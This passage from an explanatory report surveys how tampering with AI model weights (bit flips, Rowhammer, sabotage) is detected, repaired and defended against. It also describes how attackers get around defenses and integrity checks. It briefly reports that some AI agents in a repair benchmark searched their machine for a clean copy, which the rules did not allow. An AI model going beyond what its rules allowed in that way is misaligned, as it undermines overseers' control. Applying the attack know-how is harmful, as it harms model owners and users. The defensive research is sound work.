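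ByteDance also denied that the sabotage had disrupted 8,000 graphics processors, according to Computing's *ByteDance fires intern for sabotage of AI project*. Someone circulated a recording supposedly of the intern discussing the malicious code, but others immediately called it a fake, according to *Alleged damage of 10 million dollars*.

The confirmed facts are that someone with ordinary access to a company's systems deliberately interfered with the training of an AI model. They don't include how long this went on before anyone noticed, how it was discovered or how much worse any model became. The case also involved a model in training, not one in use.

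The public learned of the sabotage about two months after ByteDance dismissed the intern. Chen, in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*, reports that the company made its statement after widespread speculation on Chinese social media. Without that speculation, the case might never have become public.

### How far accidents can tell us about attacks

The software faults show that a capable company can take weeks to find the cause of a loss of quality, even when many users are complaining. They don't give a reliable average time, because only some cases become public. Companies have little reason to write a long report about a fault they fixed within an hour, so the published cases make the typical fault seem to last longer than it does. But undiscovered faults are also missing from the record, and those may have lasted longest.

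An attack on the weights could be harder to find than these bugs. The engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI could check a list of recent changes to their software and undo them one by one, but a bit flipped in memory would not be on that list. A bit flip also affects only one server, while the Claude bugs affected many. And attackers can choose what to damage, so they can try to avoid obvious signs such as Thai characters in an English reply.

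Damaged weights should in one respect be easier to investigate than the approximation bug in Claude, which came and went. A flipped bit stays wrong until someone overwrites it. Engineers who sent the same prompt to the damaged server and to a healthy one could keep seeing a difference, but they would first have to suspect the damaged server.

Experience with defective chips shows a good deal about how hard it is to find bad hardware, but little about how much harm a deliberately chosen bit flip would do. Manufacturing defects corrupt numbers regardless of what they are used for, and many of the resulting errors do no harm. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a data-center graphics processor, describes errors that change several bits at once and affect neighboring calculations together. An attacker who knows the weights, however, may need to flip only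 one bit, chosen because the model depends on it.

### Would the public know about a real attack?

None of the incidents above was a hostile change to the weights of a model in use. The changes that Eclypsium and Stealthium made to running models were demonstrations, and Johnivan's report of no real attacks covered only OneFlip. Establishing that no real case is public would take a systematic search of security reports and court records.

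Even if there were none, that would be weak evidence that no attacks had happened. For an attack to become public, someone has to notice the damage, trace it to the weights, conclude that it was deliberate and then publish the finding. Let d be the probability that all of this happens for any one attack. If there have been n independent attacks, the probability that none is public is

(1 − d)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that owners notice one attack in four, identify one in five of those as an attack, and publish one in five of those. Then d, the chance that an attack becomes public, is 1%. If there had been 50 attacks, the chance that none would be public is about 61%. Someone who initially thought 50 attacks and no attacks equally likely should therefore respond to the lack of public cases by raising the probability of no attacks only from 50% to 62%. If d were 20%, 50 attacks would almost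 certainly have produced at least one public case, so the lack of any would be strong evidence against there having been 50 attacks.

The true value of d is unknown, but it must be higher for collapse than for partial degradation, which is much harder to notice. A lack of public cases is therefore stronger evidence against attacks that cause collapse than against subtler ones.

Although the lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened, it gives no reason to think that some have. We would expect the same lack of reports if nobody had tried, and attackers usually have easier ways to do harm. Estimates of how common these attacks are will have to rest mostly on such considerations until more owners routinely check the weights of their running models and report what they find.

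## What can reveal a changed weight?

An owner can detect a single flipped bit with near certainty by checking the weights instead of the model's answers. This check works equally well whether the change slightly lowers the model's quality or makes it collapse. But many owners check only the file, and the damage may be in the copy loaded into memory. Customers can't inspect the weights, although some can detect a changed model with as few as ten one-token queries per check. Researchers have tested these query methods on changes much larger than a handful of bit flips.

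### Fingerprints and signed files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, its fingerprint. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces a 256-bit fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and flipping one bit of the file changes about half the fingerprint's bits. The chance that a damaged file has the same fingerprint as the original is about 1 in 2^256, a number with 78 digits. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a match on purpose.

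Adding up the weights would be much less reliable. Suppose two weights are 5 and 8, and an attacker flips the bit worth 4 in each. They become 1 and 12, and the sum is still 13.

The computer has to read every weight to calculate a fingerprint. At two gigabytes a second, this takes eight seconds for a model with eight billion 16-bit weights. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but not where or how much it matters.

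The owner also has to know the correct fingerprint. An intruder who replaces a file on a website may be able to replace the fingerprint published next to it, so publishers use digital signatures. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In the format developed by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the publisher lists the fingerprint of every file in the model and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so users can check a model without altering or repackaging it.

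A signed list used to check a model has to cover every part of it. *BadEngram* (2026) describes a backdoor in language models that look up stored information in a memory table. The attack changes the weights that connect the table to the rest of the model, so a check of the table alone would miss it. When the researchers checked a full model against a signed list, the intact version passed and the altered one failed.

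NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalog since March 2025, but a signature protects only users who check it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's software automatically checks downloaded files for errors, but users have to check the signature separately with other tools. Google (2025) recommends checking the signature when someone uploads a model, chooses it for an application or uses it to train another. Google's guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the systems that trained the model. If the model was already malicious when the publisher signed it, the signature will still be valid.

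### The copy in memory

Checking the file cannot detect changes to the weights after they load. In their laboratory test, Stojaczyk and Tinoco ran the same command with the same question twice and got answers with fundamentally different meanings. The file on disk had not changed, so it would have passed a signature check before each run.

The owner can apply the same hash function to the weights in memory. Software often rearranges or converts weights as it loads them, so the owner needs a fingerprint of the loaded version, taken when it is known to be intact. The check has to run repeatedly. If it runs every hour, damage that begins at a random time lasts half an hour on average before the next check. The busy model in the earlier example gave 20,000 extra wrong answers a day, so half an hour of damage would add about 400 wrong answers instead of a million.

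Hardware attestation lets a customer check a machine remotely. A protected part of the chip, called the root of trust, fingerprints the software, and sometimes the model, as they load. It signs the fingerprints with a key that should never leave the chip, and the customer compares them with the expected values. This can show that the machine started with the right model. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check at loading time does not guarantee that the weights stay intact while the model runs. The DDRop experiments showed that someone with physical access could forge such evidence on some Intel systems.

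### Checksums while the model runs

Some methods check the weights each time the processor reads them. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, divided the 8-bit weights of image classifiers into groups and stored two bits for each group. To calculate these bits, the program reverses the signs of some weights according to a secret key and adds up the group. If the sum is M, the two stored bits are

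⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one.

Suppose a group contains 5, −3, 12 and 20, and the key reverses none of the signs. The sum is 34, and 34/128 rounds down to 0, which is even. Flipping the highest bit of the 5 turns it into −123, so the sum becomes −94. Then −94/128 rounds down to −1, which is odd, so the check detects the change. Flipping the lowest bit of the 5 instead makes the sum 33, which still gives 0, so the check misses it.

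Flipping the highest bit always moves the sum by 128, so RADAR always catches a single such flip in a group. It catches a smaller change of size d only if the change carries the sum past a multiple of 128. If the remainder of M is equally likely to take any value, the chance of catching the change is d/128, which is one half for the second-highest bit and less than 1% for the lowest.

In each of 100 trials on ResNet-18, Li and colleagues flipped ten bits chosen by Rakin and colleagues' method. RADAR caught 9.6 of them on average, which is about what the formula predicts. The highest bit accounted for 91.3% of the flips, and if the rest all hit the second-highest bit, RADAR should catch 95.7% in total. An owner who only wants to know whether the model is damaged needs to catch just one of the ten.

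RADAR is less suitable for detecting partial degradation because it is most likely to miss the flips that change a weight least. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker would need many more of these flips to do the same damage. In a smaller network, about 30 flips of the second-highest bit did as much harm as ten flips of the highest bit. Storing a third bit per group would let RADAR catch flips of the second-highest bit.

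The program can also respond to a failed check by setting every weight in the group to zero. With groups of 512 weights, this raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.2% to 60.7%, compared with 69.8% before the attack. This is useful in an emergency, but the model remains less accurate than before the attack until someone reloads the correct weights.

In a simulation of a small processor, RADAR added 1.8% to the running time of ResNet-18 and needed 5.6 kilobytes of storage. A standard error-detecting code added about 10% and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

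Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, calculated one eight-bit fingerprint for each protected layer. The method starts with a table T that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order. It goes through the weights in a secret order and updates the fingerprint h with each weight x:

new h = T(h ⊕ x).

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Different values of h always give different results at the next step, so changing a single weight always changes the final fingerprint. If several weights in a layer change, there is about a 1 in 256 chance that their effects cancel out and the fingerprint stays the same.

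HASHTAG protects only the layers that a preliminary analysis identifies as most sensitive. In tests with Rakin and colleagues' method, it detected every attack, sometimes by checking a single layer, and gave no false alarms. It added less than 1% to the running time. But this detection rate depends on the attacker changing weights in a protected layer. CoarseHammer, for example, damages the small high-precision tensors outside the quantized weights, so a check would have to cover those too.

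SILK is a hardware design for checking the weights of quantized language models. It hides check bits in the lowest bits of the weights, choosing the changes to the weights so that they do little harm. On average, this raised perplexity by less than 0.4% in the 4-bit models tested. A circuit between the memory and the processor checks the weights as they arrive, and no result leaves the chip until the check is complete, so a changed weight can be caught before the model gives a wrong answer.

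In a model with half a billion weights, SILK's check added 0.41% to the time needed to read them all. Qi and colleagues calculate that an attacker with 64 attempts would have about a 1 in 2^122 chance of getting altered weights past it. SILK would also catch changes made by a device that writes directly to memory, the kind of access Eclypsium used. However, it requires new hardware, and Qi and colleagues tested the design in simulations, not on a finished chip. It also relies on the chip and on the software that inserts the check bits, and it does not cover physical attacks.

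### Comparing the raw outputs for one input

An owner can also check the weights indirectly by running the same input at different times and comparing the raw outputs. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) stored one input and the list of numbers the intact model produced just before choosing the next token. It later ran the input again and treated any difference as a sign of damage.

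The test covered ten language models with 1 to 30 billion weights, with 500,000 random single-bit flips per model. Depending on the model, the comparison detected 8–48% of the flips with an input of one token, 91.1–99.8% with 200 tokens, and 97–99.9% with 1,000 tokens. A longer input sends more numbers through each weight, so a small change has more chances to affect the result.

Running the 200-token check after every reply added 1.0–7.7% to the running time, which an owner could reduce by checking less often. Tahmasivand and colleagues also tested the check against two attacks that remove a model's safety behavior with 5 to 25 flips. It detected every attempt, but they tried those attacks on only one model.

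#### Why one input can be enough

The sample-size formula from the section on unnoticed damage also explains why raw outputs are so informative. Suppose a measurement varies from run to run with a standard deviation of σ, and damage shifts its average by Δ. To detect the shift by the same 5% and 80% standards, the owner needs about

N = 12.4 × (σ/Δ)²

measurements before the damage and as many after it. A graded answer is either right or wrong, so at 80% accuracy σ is 0.4. For a two-point loss, Δ is 0.02 and N is about 5,000. If a flip shifts a raw output by as much as its normal variation, N is 13. If the shift is ten times the variation, one measurement on each side is enough. And if an intact model always gives exactly the same numbers, any difference at all proves that something has changed.

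The comparison doesn't show whether the model has become worse, since a harmless flip or a software update can also cause an alarm. The owner still has to find the cause, but an alarm justifies a full check of the weights.

#### Why an input can miss a change

A changed weight affects the output only if the input uses that weight. If a neuron outputs zero for every token in the test input, changing the weights that multiply its output has no effect. In a mixture-of-experts model, damage to an expert has no effect if the model sends no test tokens to that expert. Language models also keep a separate list of numbers for each token in their vocabulary, and a test may never look up the damaged list.

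Rounding can also hide a change. In the BF16 format, for example, a change of 0.001 in a sum just above 1 often disappears. Most of the flips that LM-Fix missed were in the lowest bits of the weights and did not noticeably affect perplexity. That suggests they were generally harmless, though perplexity on ordinary text might not reflect damage to a rare task.

Using several varied inputs reduces the risk of missing a change. *VerIDeep* (2018) proposed designing inputs to detect such changes. A customer who has the correct model creates "sensitive samples", inputs for which the output changes strongly when the weights change. The customer sends them to the company that runs the model and compares the outputs with those of the correct model. These samples could reveal changes that ordinary inputs did not.

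A backdoor is often easier to detect by comparing the network's raw outputs with the original ones than by testing its accuracy. The altered weight usually takes part in the calculation even without the trigger, so the raw outputs can change when the answer doesn't. The comparison would still miss the backdoor if that weight's input were zero for all the test examples.

#### Where to set the threshold

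LM-Fix works only if an intact model gives exactly the same numbers every time. This is possible if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same, or if special software keeps that number from affecting the results. Otherwise, rounding differences cause false alarms. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies.

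Karvonen and colleagues measure how much a correct model's results vary across acceptable hardware and software, and flag only results outside that range. Their method checks a provider's replies against a trusted copy of the model that uses the same random numbers. When both sides run the model correctly, over 98% of the tokens match.

A comparison of about 300 output tokens could reliably reveal that a provider had quantized a model to four bits. If the provider also sent compressed records of the model's internal activations, two tokens were enough. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect from the text alone. A slightly wrong calculation often produces the same tokens as a correct one, and matching tokens give no direct evidence of an error.

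A threshold loose enough to allow for more kinds of hardware also hides more damage. The standard version of the test could not reliably detect that one model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when results from different graphics cards were pooled, but it could within a few thousand tokens when the hardware matched. An owner who wants to detect small changes should therefore compare each server with its own earlier results.

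Detection also depends on which numbers the owner compares. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that TOPLOC, an earlier method that records the largest values in the last layer, misses some changes that barely affect those values. These include "low-rank" edits, such as ROME's. TensorCommitments instead checks selected layers throughout the model.

### Tests by customers

A customer who uses a model over the internet usually sees only its replies. *You've Changed* (2025) compared statistical features of models' text, using 2,000 generated reviews per model. Newer methods need far fewer queries because they look for small changes in the probabilities the model uses to generate text.

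#### Using the model's probabilities

Some providers report the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They did this ten times on each of two dates and averaged each token's log probability for each date. They measured the change as the average difference between the two dates' averages.

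To check whether a score could be due to chance, they pooled the 20 replies and repeatedly split them at random into two groups of ten. If few random splits gave a score as high as the real one, the model had probably changed.

The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five open models. Given one altered and one unaltered model picked at random, the test would score the altered one higher 91.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a test of 100 multiple-choice questions, each asked ten times, the figure was 87.8%. At one commercial model's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with the new method and $332 with the multiple-choice test.

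They also monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None of the four providers they contacted about earlier suspected changes confirmed one. Two did not reply, and the other two would not give details. The test can't distinguish an attack from a software update. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported the probabilities it requires.

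#### Using only the text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method that doesn't need those probabilities. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output. These near-ties make ordinary test scores noisy, but they are also very sensitive to changes in the weights.

Suppose the model's score for its favorite token exceeds that of the runner-up by g. At temperature τ, if we ignore all other tokens, the favorite appears with probability

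1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)).

If two tokens are tied for the highest score, the gap g between their scores is 0 and each appears half the time. At a temperature τ of 0.001, a changed weight that raises one score by 0.01 makes that token appear 99.995% of the time. But if g is 1, the favorite appears practically every time both before and after the change. Most prompts are like this, so they don't reveal the changed weight.

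B3IT sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get different replies. It then collects 50 replies to each of five of these prompts as a baseline. Each later check takes three replies per prompt, or 15 queries. At the same cost, B3IT ranked an altered model above an unaltered one about 90% of the time, while the next-best text-only method did so 61% of the time.

The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A provider's public log confirmed one of them, the replacement of one model with another. B3IT needs suitable prompts, which the researchers found for only 78% of the 131 services in a separate survey.

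| Method | What the customer needs | Queries or output per check |
|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | replies only | 2,000 generated texts |
| Probability tracking | reported probabilities | 10 one-token replies, plus 10 from before |
| B3IT | replies only, and prompts with near-ties | 15 one-token replies, plus 250 from before |
| Token comparison in *DiFR* | a trusted copy of the same model | about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantization |

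#### Would these tests detect a few flipped bits?

Tracking a model's output probabilities would probably reveal flips that seriously damage every copy of the model, because a flip that wrecks a model should change its probabilities on almost any prompt. Detection is much less certain when the damage is milder or narrower. None of the studies of probability tracking tested a handful of flips. The smallest pruning they tested removed about one weight in 1,000, or eight million weights in a model with eight billion, and quantizing a model changes nearly all of its weights.

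A customer's queries may also never reach the damaged copy. If one of a provider's 100 servers has a flipped bit and requests go to servers at random, 15 queries have only a 14% chance of reaching it. If one did, a single odd reply would look like ordinary noise. The same tests would be much more effective if the provider ran them on each server separately.

A dishonest provider could recognize the test queries and send them to an intact model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends test prompts that look like ordinary requests, unlike a prompt that is just the letter "x".

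### Finding and repairing the damage

An owner with an intact copy can find every changed bit by comparing the two copies. Reloading the model is even easier, but it makes sense to save the damaged version first as evidence. The positions of the changed bits might indicate a weak memory chip or an intruder.

Some methods repair the model without reloading it. LM-Fix compares each layer's output with a stored record to find the damaged layer, then uses extra stored data to work out the original weights. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer and was more than 100 times as fast as a full reload, but the extra data takes up 1.9–5% as much memory as the model. *BitFlipScope* (2025) can find the damaged layer and bit if it has an intact copy of the model for comparison. Without one, it can narrow the search only to a block of layers.

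AI agents can sometimes repair a network without an intact copy. In *Bench the Weights* (November 2026), Faro, Lopardo and colleagues gave agents 42 damaged networks with 1 to 230 million weights. Another AI agent had planted two or three faults in each, affecting up to 3% of the weights. The agents being tested had 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times. They knew the network's current score and a higher score that a network of the same design had reached, but nobody told them that anything had been changed.

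The best of 19 AI models, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, and at least 75% on 30 or 31 of the 42 problems. GPT-6.2 Sol came second with an average of 49%, and most of the others recovered between 10% and 38%. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% in 25 minutes but 83% in two hours.

Thirteen of the models found a fault in at least two-thirds of their trials. This was a lenient test, because an agent got credit for editing any part of the network that contained altered weights, and many parts did. The usual failure after finding a fault was to undo a correct repair because the score had not improved. The faults were designed so that fixing one alone recovered less than 20% of the loss. Stronger agents more often compared the network before and after a repair on the same inputs, which makes a small improvement easier to see.

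These faults differ greatly from those of a bit-flip attack. In a network of median size, 3% of the weights is about 690,000, whereas ten flips in a language model with eight billion weights alter at most ten weights, or one in 800 million. The planted faults mostly rearranged healthy weights or changed their signs, so the weights still looked normal. A flipped exponent bit can produce an enormous number that a simple search would find at once, but a flipped sign in one ordinary weight could be far harder to find than anything in the benchmark, though easy to undo once found.

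The owner of a damaged network should first search for a clean copy. The benchmark's rules didn't allow this, though six of the AI models searched their machine for one. The benchmark is therefore most relevant when no intact copy exists, for example if something went wrong during training.

### When the checking software is compromised

Most of these checks are reliable only if the attacker cannot interfere with them. That is a reasonable assumption for a Rowhammer attacker who can flip only a few bits. Javaheripi and Koushanfar note that their secret data takes up less than five kilobytes, a very small target. But an intruder with administrator rights could replace the checking program with one that always reports a match. Fingerprints, checksums and fixed-input comparisons on that machine would then appear normal even if the weights were badly damaged.

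Checking the weights also won't detect bit flips in the model's compiled code. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023) warns that checks compiled into the same program can become targets too. A fixed-input comparison could still reveal the damage, if the comparison itself is sound, because it tests the whole calculation.

It is safer to keep the stored inputs and correct outputs on a separate machine and compare the model's outputs there. The intruder would then have to fake the outputs themselves, not just a report that all is well. An intruder who can recognize the test inputs could still do this by answering them with an intact copy of the model, so the tests should vary and look like normal requests.

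Even then, an outside test can miss a backdoor if it doesn't include the trigger, or damage that affects only rare requests. The owner could find such changes by reading the machine's memory with equipment the intruder doesn't control and comparing the weights there with an intact copy. But the owner would first need a reason to suspect that machine.

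## Can models be made harder to damage?

Researchers have designed many defenses to limit the harm a changed weight can do, and most work well against the attacks their designers tried. Some forced an attacker to flip tens or hundreds of times as many bits. But later attacks got around several of these defenses, sometimes with fewer than ten flips. Mathematical proofs give the strongest guarantees, though so far they cover only fairly small networks and changes to one weight at a time.

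### Limits on the size of numbers

A flipped exponent bit can turn 0.5 into 32,768, so one simple defense is to reject any weight outside the range found in the undamaged model. This takes little computation and stops the most extreme changes. But it can't be the only protection for a language model, because Guo and colleagues wrecked seven of them with single flips that all kept the changed weights within that range.

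Ranger instead limits activations to the largest values seen on a fifth of the training data. If a layer normally produces at most 8 and a damaged neuron produces 32,764.5, Ranger passes on 8, which is still wrong but no longer outweighs all the other values.

Ranger should help most in floating-point networks. In the 8-bit classifiers that Abumandour and colleagues tested, 91% of the activation layers already had the limits Ranger imposes, so adding it changed almost nothing.

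### Binary networks

Quantization can go as far as one bit per weight, making every weight either +1 or −1. A flip can then change a weight by at most 2, and no weight is much larger than the rest. Abumandour and colleagues report that Rakin and colleagues' method needed an average of 541 flips to ruin a small classifier with one-bit weights, up from 28.

*RA-BNN* (2021) makes the activations binary too, and widens the layers to recover some of the lost accuracy. After 5,000 flips, its accuracy on photographs with 1,000 possible labels was still about 37%, while that of an ordinary binary network fell to 4.3%.

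Galil and colleagues later trained a binary ResNet-18 by the same recipe and attacked it with their own method. Three flips removed 61% of its accuracy and five removed 90%. Their method targets large weights, and binary weights are all the same size, so the flips may have hit numbers that the recipe leaves in a more precise format. Abumandour and colleagues point out that binary networks usually keep a few such numbers, because making them binary as well would lower accuracy too much.

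Binary networks also have to be trained from scratch, and they are less accurate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Aegis*, measured accuracy losses of 1 to 11 percentage points on eight combinations of network and image collection. They also found that binary weights can make it easier to plant a backdoor. One attack needed 206 flips in an ordinary network but only 50 in the binary version to reach about the same success rate.

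### Several exits and training with simulated faults

Aegis, the defense that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a small classifier, called an exit, to each of many layers. For each image, the program picks a few exits at random, usually three to five. It accepts the answer from the first one that is confident enough, or from the last one if none is. A flip in a late layer then has no effect on images classified at an earlier exit.

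The random choice matters because an attacker could otherwise concentrate on the most-used exits. In one network with fixed exits, more than 75% of images left through just three of them. *An Empirical Study of Aegis* (Saragih, Goel and colleagues, 2024), a student project, found that even random exits are used unevenly on easy images such as handwritten digits, because the early classifiers are already confident.

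Aegis also trains the extra classifiers on simulated faults. It copies the network, flips the bits that affect its errors most, and trains the classifiers to give the right answer from both the damaged copy's activations and the original's. In tests with one backdoor attack, this training lowered the success rate by a further 2 to 13 percentage points.

It is less clear whether the faults themselves help. When Saragih and colleagues instead trained the exits on rotated, shifted and blurred images, the same attack succeeded less often in all four networks they compared. But most of the differences were small, and success rates were already close to the 10% expected by chance.

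Aegis reduces accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. It enlarged one network from 58.3 to 65.6 megabytes, and a much smaller one from 1.9 to 6.1. It also made the networks faster, because they classify most images before reaching the final layer. On two small computers, the average answer took 46–59% of the original time.

The number of flips needed to reduce a network to guessing rose in all eight tests. The 38-fold increase mentioned earlier was from 7 flips to 269, but in five of the eight tests the number rose less than fourfold.

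### Random extra operations

*ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) adds meaningless operations at random while the model runs. An attacker who has worked out in advance which bits to flip then hits effectively random bits instead. Unlike most of the other defenses, the method protects the compiled program as well as the weights.

This defense assumes that the attacker cannot see the altered model and that random flips do little harm. The second assumption is reasonable for most bits in a quantized network, but not for 32-bit weights. By the earlier estimate for VGG16, 50 random flips have about an even chance of including a damaging one.

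Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who responds by flipping more bits. Even if a defense prevents a collapse, such an attacker may still cause a smaller loss of accuracy, which is harder to notice. If accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, for example, an owner would need about 150 graded answers to confirm the drop, whereas a few wrong answers in a row can expose a collapsed model. A defense that only limits the harm can therefore leave the owner with a damaged model and no warning, so it works best combined with a check of the weights.

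### Extra protection for the most sensitive weights

A program could store three copies of every weight and use the value that at least two of them share, but this would triple the memory needed for the weights. Protecting only the most sensitive 1% of the weights this way would increase it by only 2%.

Galil and colleagues tried this idea against Rakin and colleagues' method, with up to ten flips. The table shows the average relative accuracy drop.

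| Network | No protection | About 0.001% of weights protected | About 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.94 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

According to the paper, protecting 1% of the weights is enough to nullify the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy. The losses of zero reported for other models also look too low. Ten flips among the unprotected 99% of the weights would surely have done some damage, so the attack probably kept targeting protected weights instead of switching to unprotected ones.

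A separate test with 100,000 random sign flips avoids this problem. Protecting the largest 1% of the weights greatly reduced the damage in 16 fragile networks, while protecting a random 20% barely helped.

Guarding a small share of the weights is much less promising for models with floating-point weights. In most of the classifiers that Hong and colleagues tested, nearly half of the weights could do serious harm if changed, so guarding 1% would leave nearly all of those exposed.

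*SANAI* protects whole layers. In one ResNet-18, the most sensitive 1% of the weights sit in layers that make up 24.8% of the network, and protecting those layers kept accuracy at 95.0% when 6% of the bits in them were wrong. This error rate is about 1,600 times the share of bits that could flip in the server on which CoarseHammer ran. But the method stores its repair data in the network's other weights, and the test assumed those weights had no errors.

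Another option is to protect only the highest bit in each weight, where a flip does the most damage. *DeepNcode* (2024) analyzed the results of three attack methods and found that 80.4% of the changes to 8-bit weights involved this bit. If it is protected, an attacker can still target the next bit, but has to flip more bits in total.

*DeepNcode* stores each weight as a longer code, and valid codes differ in enough bits that the program can recognize and repair small errors. Galil and colleagues argue that an attacker could flip enough bits to turn one valid code into another, and the program would then accept the wrong weight. The code still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to flip more bits per weight.

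### Proofs that a flip cannot change the answer

Tests can only show that particular attacks fail. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* presents BFAVerifier, a tool that tries to prove that no bit flip in any one weight can change the label the model assigns to a given input or to similar inputs.

A small example from the paper shows what the tool has to check. A network has two labels, with scores of 0 and −0.14, so it picks the first. The second score is a weight multiplied by an input of 1. The weight is stored as the 4-bit code 1111, which stands for −1, and each step is worth 1/7, so the weight is about −0.14. Flipping one bit can change the −1 to −2, −3, −5 or 7. The first three values lower the second score further, but 7 raises it to 1, so the network picks the second label.

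BFAVerifier checks all of a weight's possible values at once by replacing the weight with a range that contains them and working out the highest and lowest score each label could get. If the correct label always scores highest, the weight is safe. If not, the tool splits the range into smaller parts and tries again, which often succeeds because the estimates become tighter. It checks any remaining weights with an exact search, which can be very slow. In the example, the negative values pass, but the tool would correctly report the weight as vulnerable because of the 7.

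The researchers tested networks with 30 to 5,120 neurons between input and output, and up to about six million weights. Some recognized handwritten digits and others produced collision-avoidance advice for drones. The tool could prove that most of the networks were safe in this sense, and its range method was up to 30 times as fast as checking each possible flip separately. When it can't prove that a network is safe, it lists the weights that need protection, which might be as few as 0.01% of the total.

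The proofs cover up to four flips, but only in the same weight. Covering every combination of flips would be far harder because the largest network has about 48 million weight bits, which gives about 10^15 possible pairs of flips and 10^70 possible sets of ten. Evans and Tanner's bound applies to changes in many weights at once, but it is far too small to rule out harm from a flipped exponent bit.

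A proof also covers only the inputs it was made for. A drone's collision system has a few inputs with known ranges, so proofs could cover much of what it will encounter. Nobody could list a chatbot's inputs this way. Language models are also much larger than the networks in these tests. Even one with three billion weights is about 500 times as large as the largest network tested.

### Attackers who know about the defense

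Researchers usually test a new defense against existing attacks, which can make it look much stronger than it is because those attacks were not designed to get around it. In Galil and colleagues' simplest example, a defense stores each weight θ as cθ, where c is a constant, and divides by c when the model runs. This shrinks any error that adds a fixed amount to the stored number. But flipping the sign of the stored number gives −cθ, which becomes −θ after the division, the same result as without the defense.

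Wang and colleagues adapted three attacks to Aegis. The attacks used 50 bit flips to try to make a network mislabel either one chosen image or any image with a trigger. The success rates below are averages over eight combinations of network and image collection.

| Attack | Aim | No defense | Aegis, original attack | Aegis, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | backdoor | 80% | 17% | 41% |
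| TA-LBF | one chosen image | 81% | 10% | 31% |
| ProFlip | backdoor | 88% | 22% | 37% |

Aegis still helped, but the adapted attacks succeeded about two to three times as often as the originals. The test included only attacks that search for particular bits. CoarseHammer, which doesn't, got past Aegis with only a few extra bit flips.

Several other defenses share this weakness. Abumandour and colleagues note that most of them protect only the weights and ignore biases and similar values. One defense was based on the assumption that these values were too small a target for Rowhammer. Others protect the layers that a particular search would choose, or add decoy weights for it to find.

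People who design attacks have reasons to present defenses as weak, and Abumandour and colleagues tested only two defenses, Ranger and Aegis. Their criticism of the others is reasonable but rests on argument, not on tests. Still, when a defense has passed only its designers' own tests, the reported number of flips is best read as an upper limit on how many an attacker would need.

### Does it help to require more flips?

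Wang and colleagues say they want to make attacks harder, not impossible. They cite research in which flipping 24 bits with Rowhammer took several hours, and an earlier attack that used 24 as the maximum. If 24 flips is the practical limit, a defense that raises the number needed from 7 to 269 works as well as one that makes the attack impossible.

The argument is strong when an attacker needs particular bits. Suppose each of those bits has a 90% chance of being in a memory cell that can flip. If the attacker needs 7 bits, the chance that all of them can flip is 48%. If the attacker needs 269, the chance that all 269 can flip is about one in two trillion. This overstates the benefit somewhat, since an attacker may be able to choose a different set of bits. But when Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory where only one bit in 100 million could flip, three earlier attacks never reduced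 any of six classifiers to guessing.

CoarseHammer did so in up to 84% of runs on the same simulated memory, because almost any flip in its target tensors is useful. On the real server, the whole attack took 24 to 32 seconds, and over 100 flips landed in the target tensors of each language model. A limit of 24 flips is therefore out of date for attackers who don't need to flip exact bits and have found memory that flips easily. The limit never applied to intruders with administrator rights, who can change as many weights as they like.

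### Protecting the model or the machine

The alternative is to stop attackers from changing the memory. This protects every weight, bias and instruction, however an attacker chooses the targets, and it doesn't make the model less accurate. Abumandour and colleagues describe two methods that would stop any Rowhammer attack by one program on another. ZebRAM leaves unused rows between rows of data and takes up to half the memory. Citadel keeps different programs' data physically apart and takes 7.2% of the memory on average. Newer memory can also count how often a program activates each row, but that requires new hardware.

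Machine defenses have failed too, as GPUThor showed with error-correcting memory (ECC). But an owner can combine them, and can remove the attacker's access by not sharing the machine.

The evidence favors protecting the machine in a data center, where the operator can choose the hardware, turn on ECC, keep customers apart and check the weights regularly. The main alternatives have little support for large language models, because the tests of Aegis, binary networks and BFAVerifier described here all used far smaller networks. Operators could also keep extra copies of the high-precision tensors. These tensors hold less than 0.04% of the stored bits in the four language models that CoarseHammer attacked, so two more copies would add less than 0.08% to the model's size. This would not prevent damage to the quantized weights, and it would need testing against an attacker who knew about it.

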